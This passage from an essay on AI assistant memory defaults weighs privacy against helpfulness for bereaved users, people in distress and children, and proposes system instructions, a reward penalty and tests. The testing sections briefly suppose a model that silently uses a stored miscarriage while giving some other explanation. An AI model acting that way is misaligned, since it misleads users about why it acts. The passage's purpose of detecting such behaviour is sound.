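If an unwelcome mention of the miscarriage would do ten times as much harm as a welcome one would do good, the assistant should be at least 91 per cent sure (10/11) that she would welcome it before bringing it up. It needs hardly any confidence to mention her preference for trains, because the harm of an unwelcome mention is close to zero. Nobody has measured these harms and benefits, and the ratio of ten is invented, but any default assumes some such ratio.

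### Children and people in distress

People often disclose the most when they are least able to judge what they want an assistant to remember. Xu and colleagues' respondents had disclosed more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. Turning off memory in advance would not have helped them, because they hadn't planned to confide. An assistant could instead save anything personal that a user writes in such a state only if the user asks it to on another day.

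But an assistant that forgets can also fail people in distress. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for months may not want to explain them again in every conversation, and an assistant that starts afresh can't notice that the thoughts are getting worse. None of the studies of memory defaults tested this group. A reasonable compromise is to let people choose to save what helps them, such as a friend to call or a plan they made with a therapist, without automatically saving everything they said on a bad night. Developers should test this with clinicians before making it a default.

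The case for strict defaults is stronger for children, because they are less able to foresee the consequences and a record that starts at 12 could follow them into adult life. Zweifel-Keegan describes American proposals that include the GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would ban companion chatbots for minors. A narrower rule would let an assistant remember that a pupil is stuck on fractions but not that her parents are divorcing.

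Even a stricter default for children has drawbacks. A lonely teenager may value being remembered as much as an elderly CareCall user does. Letting parents inspect the memory would protect some children but expose others, such as a boy who has told the assistant he is gay. The trials described here recruited adults, so the stricter default rests on caution rather than evidence that memory affects children differently.

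### From a default to actual behaviour

Software can enforce what an assistant stores, but what the assistant says depends on the model. Developers can start with a written rule, for example that the assistant should use a stored detail only if it improves the answer to the user's request, and mention it only if the user needs to know about it or has raised it in this conversation. People who write training examples and people who judge replies can then apply the same standard.

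A system instruction can put the rule into effect immediately. Kaneko and colleagues tested one that tells the assistant not to state or presuppose certain attributes, such as age, income and disability. Miscarriage isn't on the list, so the assistant could follow the instruction exactly and still bring up a user's miscarriage. Developers should add the kinds of events that people want forgotten, and Xu and colleagues' categories are a good source for these. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that providers are responsible for weakening the loop because users can't leave it on their own.

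Training could make the behaviour more dependable than an instruction. One way is to subtract a penalty from the model's reward:

reward = *H* − λ(*m* + *q*)

Here *H* is the helpfulness of a reply, *m* the number of needless mentions of personal details, *q* the number of needless personal questions, and λ the penalty for each. Suppose λ is 0.2. A reply rated 4.3 that needlessly mentions the miscarriage would score 4.1, and one rated 4.2 that leaves it out would score 4.2, so training would favour the second. Kaneko and colleagues tested prompting rather than training, so we don't know how well such a penalty would work.

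Deciding what is needless is the difficult part. To test a mention, a developer can delete it and have the reply rated again. When Kaneko and colleagues deleted every mention in their simulations, average helpfulness fell by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale. That suggests most mentions were dispensable, although their rater saw only the current conversation. The rater used in training would also need to know what the user had said earlier.

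The developer can test whether a question was necessary by generating the advice under different answers. If Nadia's itinerary is the same whether or not she says she is feeling better, the assistant had no need to ask. But if she wants to know whether a medicine is safe, her answer about whether she is pregnant may change the advice completely, so the penalty shouldn't apply to that question. Without this exception, training could produce an assistant that gives dangerous advice because it avoids asking personal questions.

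Tests have to include a memory that already holds information about a user, because the same model behaves differently with one. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put identical questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts. When asked to suggest companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time without an account but only 35 per cent in people's accounts. The apps' instructions could explain some of this difference, but adding simulated histories or profiles also changed the models' answers. Wang and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to standard tests, and they want companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic profiles. They warn that a model could pass an ordinary safety test for children and become unsafe as it accumulates memories of a child.

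Testers can also use simulated records to detect silent use of memories, which users can't see. They could submit Nadia's request many times with the miscarriage in her record and many times without it, changing nothing else. If the model leaves her evenings free more often in the first set, it is using the miscarriage, whatever explanation it gives.

To find out whether an assistant draws out more personal information than it needs, testers should compare versions that are equally helpful. Otherwise, a model could seem discreet only because it is unhelpful. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, the instruction not to mention attributes reduced leakage without making replies less helpful, so the extra leakage without that instruction brought users no measured benefit. Anonymising the stored summaries reduced leakage slightly further but made replies somewhat less helpful, so whether it is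 better depends on how much helpfulness we would give up for privacy. Testers can also guard against rewarding unhelpful models by using Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of useful memories, which a model that ignores its memory will fail.

Eventually developers need to run the comparison with real people over months, randomly assigning each person a default. They should count what users add to their records, show users those records at the end, and ask whether they are glad the assistant has each entry. This would come much closer to measuring what people endorse on reflection than a satisfaction rating after each chat.

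### The defaults with the best support

The evidence best supports a default under which the assistant doesn't state, presuppose or ask about personal details that the current request doesn't need. In simulations, this stopped memory from increasing leakage, with little loss of quality. It would also spare Nadia the reminder even if the system had wrongly stored the miscarriage.

The best default for storage is to ask new users whether they want memory, without preselecting an answer. If they do, the assistant should save ordinary preferences and projects but leave out each sensitive subject until the user allows it. People's reports of what they want forgotten support this approach, as does their difficulty finding the controls. Entries about passing events should expire, and users who want separate memories should be able to have them, but the evidence for both is weaker. A request in the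 chat to forget something should always work.

These defaults depend on value judgements that experiments cannot settle. One is that reminding Nadia of her loss is worse than making someone else explain an illness again. Another is that it is acceptable to make people who are ill take an extra step so that others are protected automatically. A third is that what people would approve of later matters more than what keeps a conversation flowing now. A company could reasonably choose differently for a product whose users mostly want help with a long illness, provided it tells them when they sign up.
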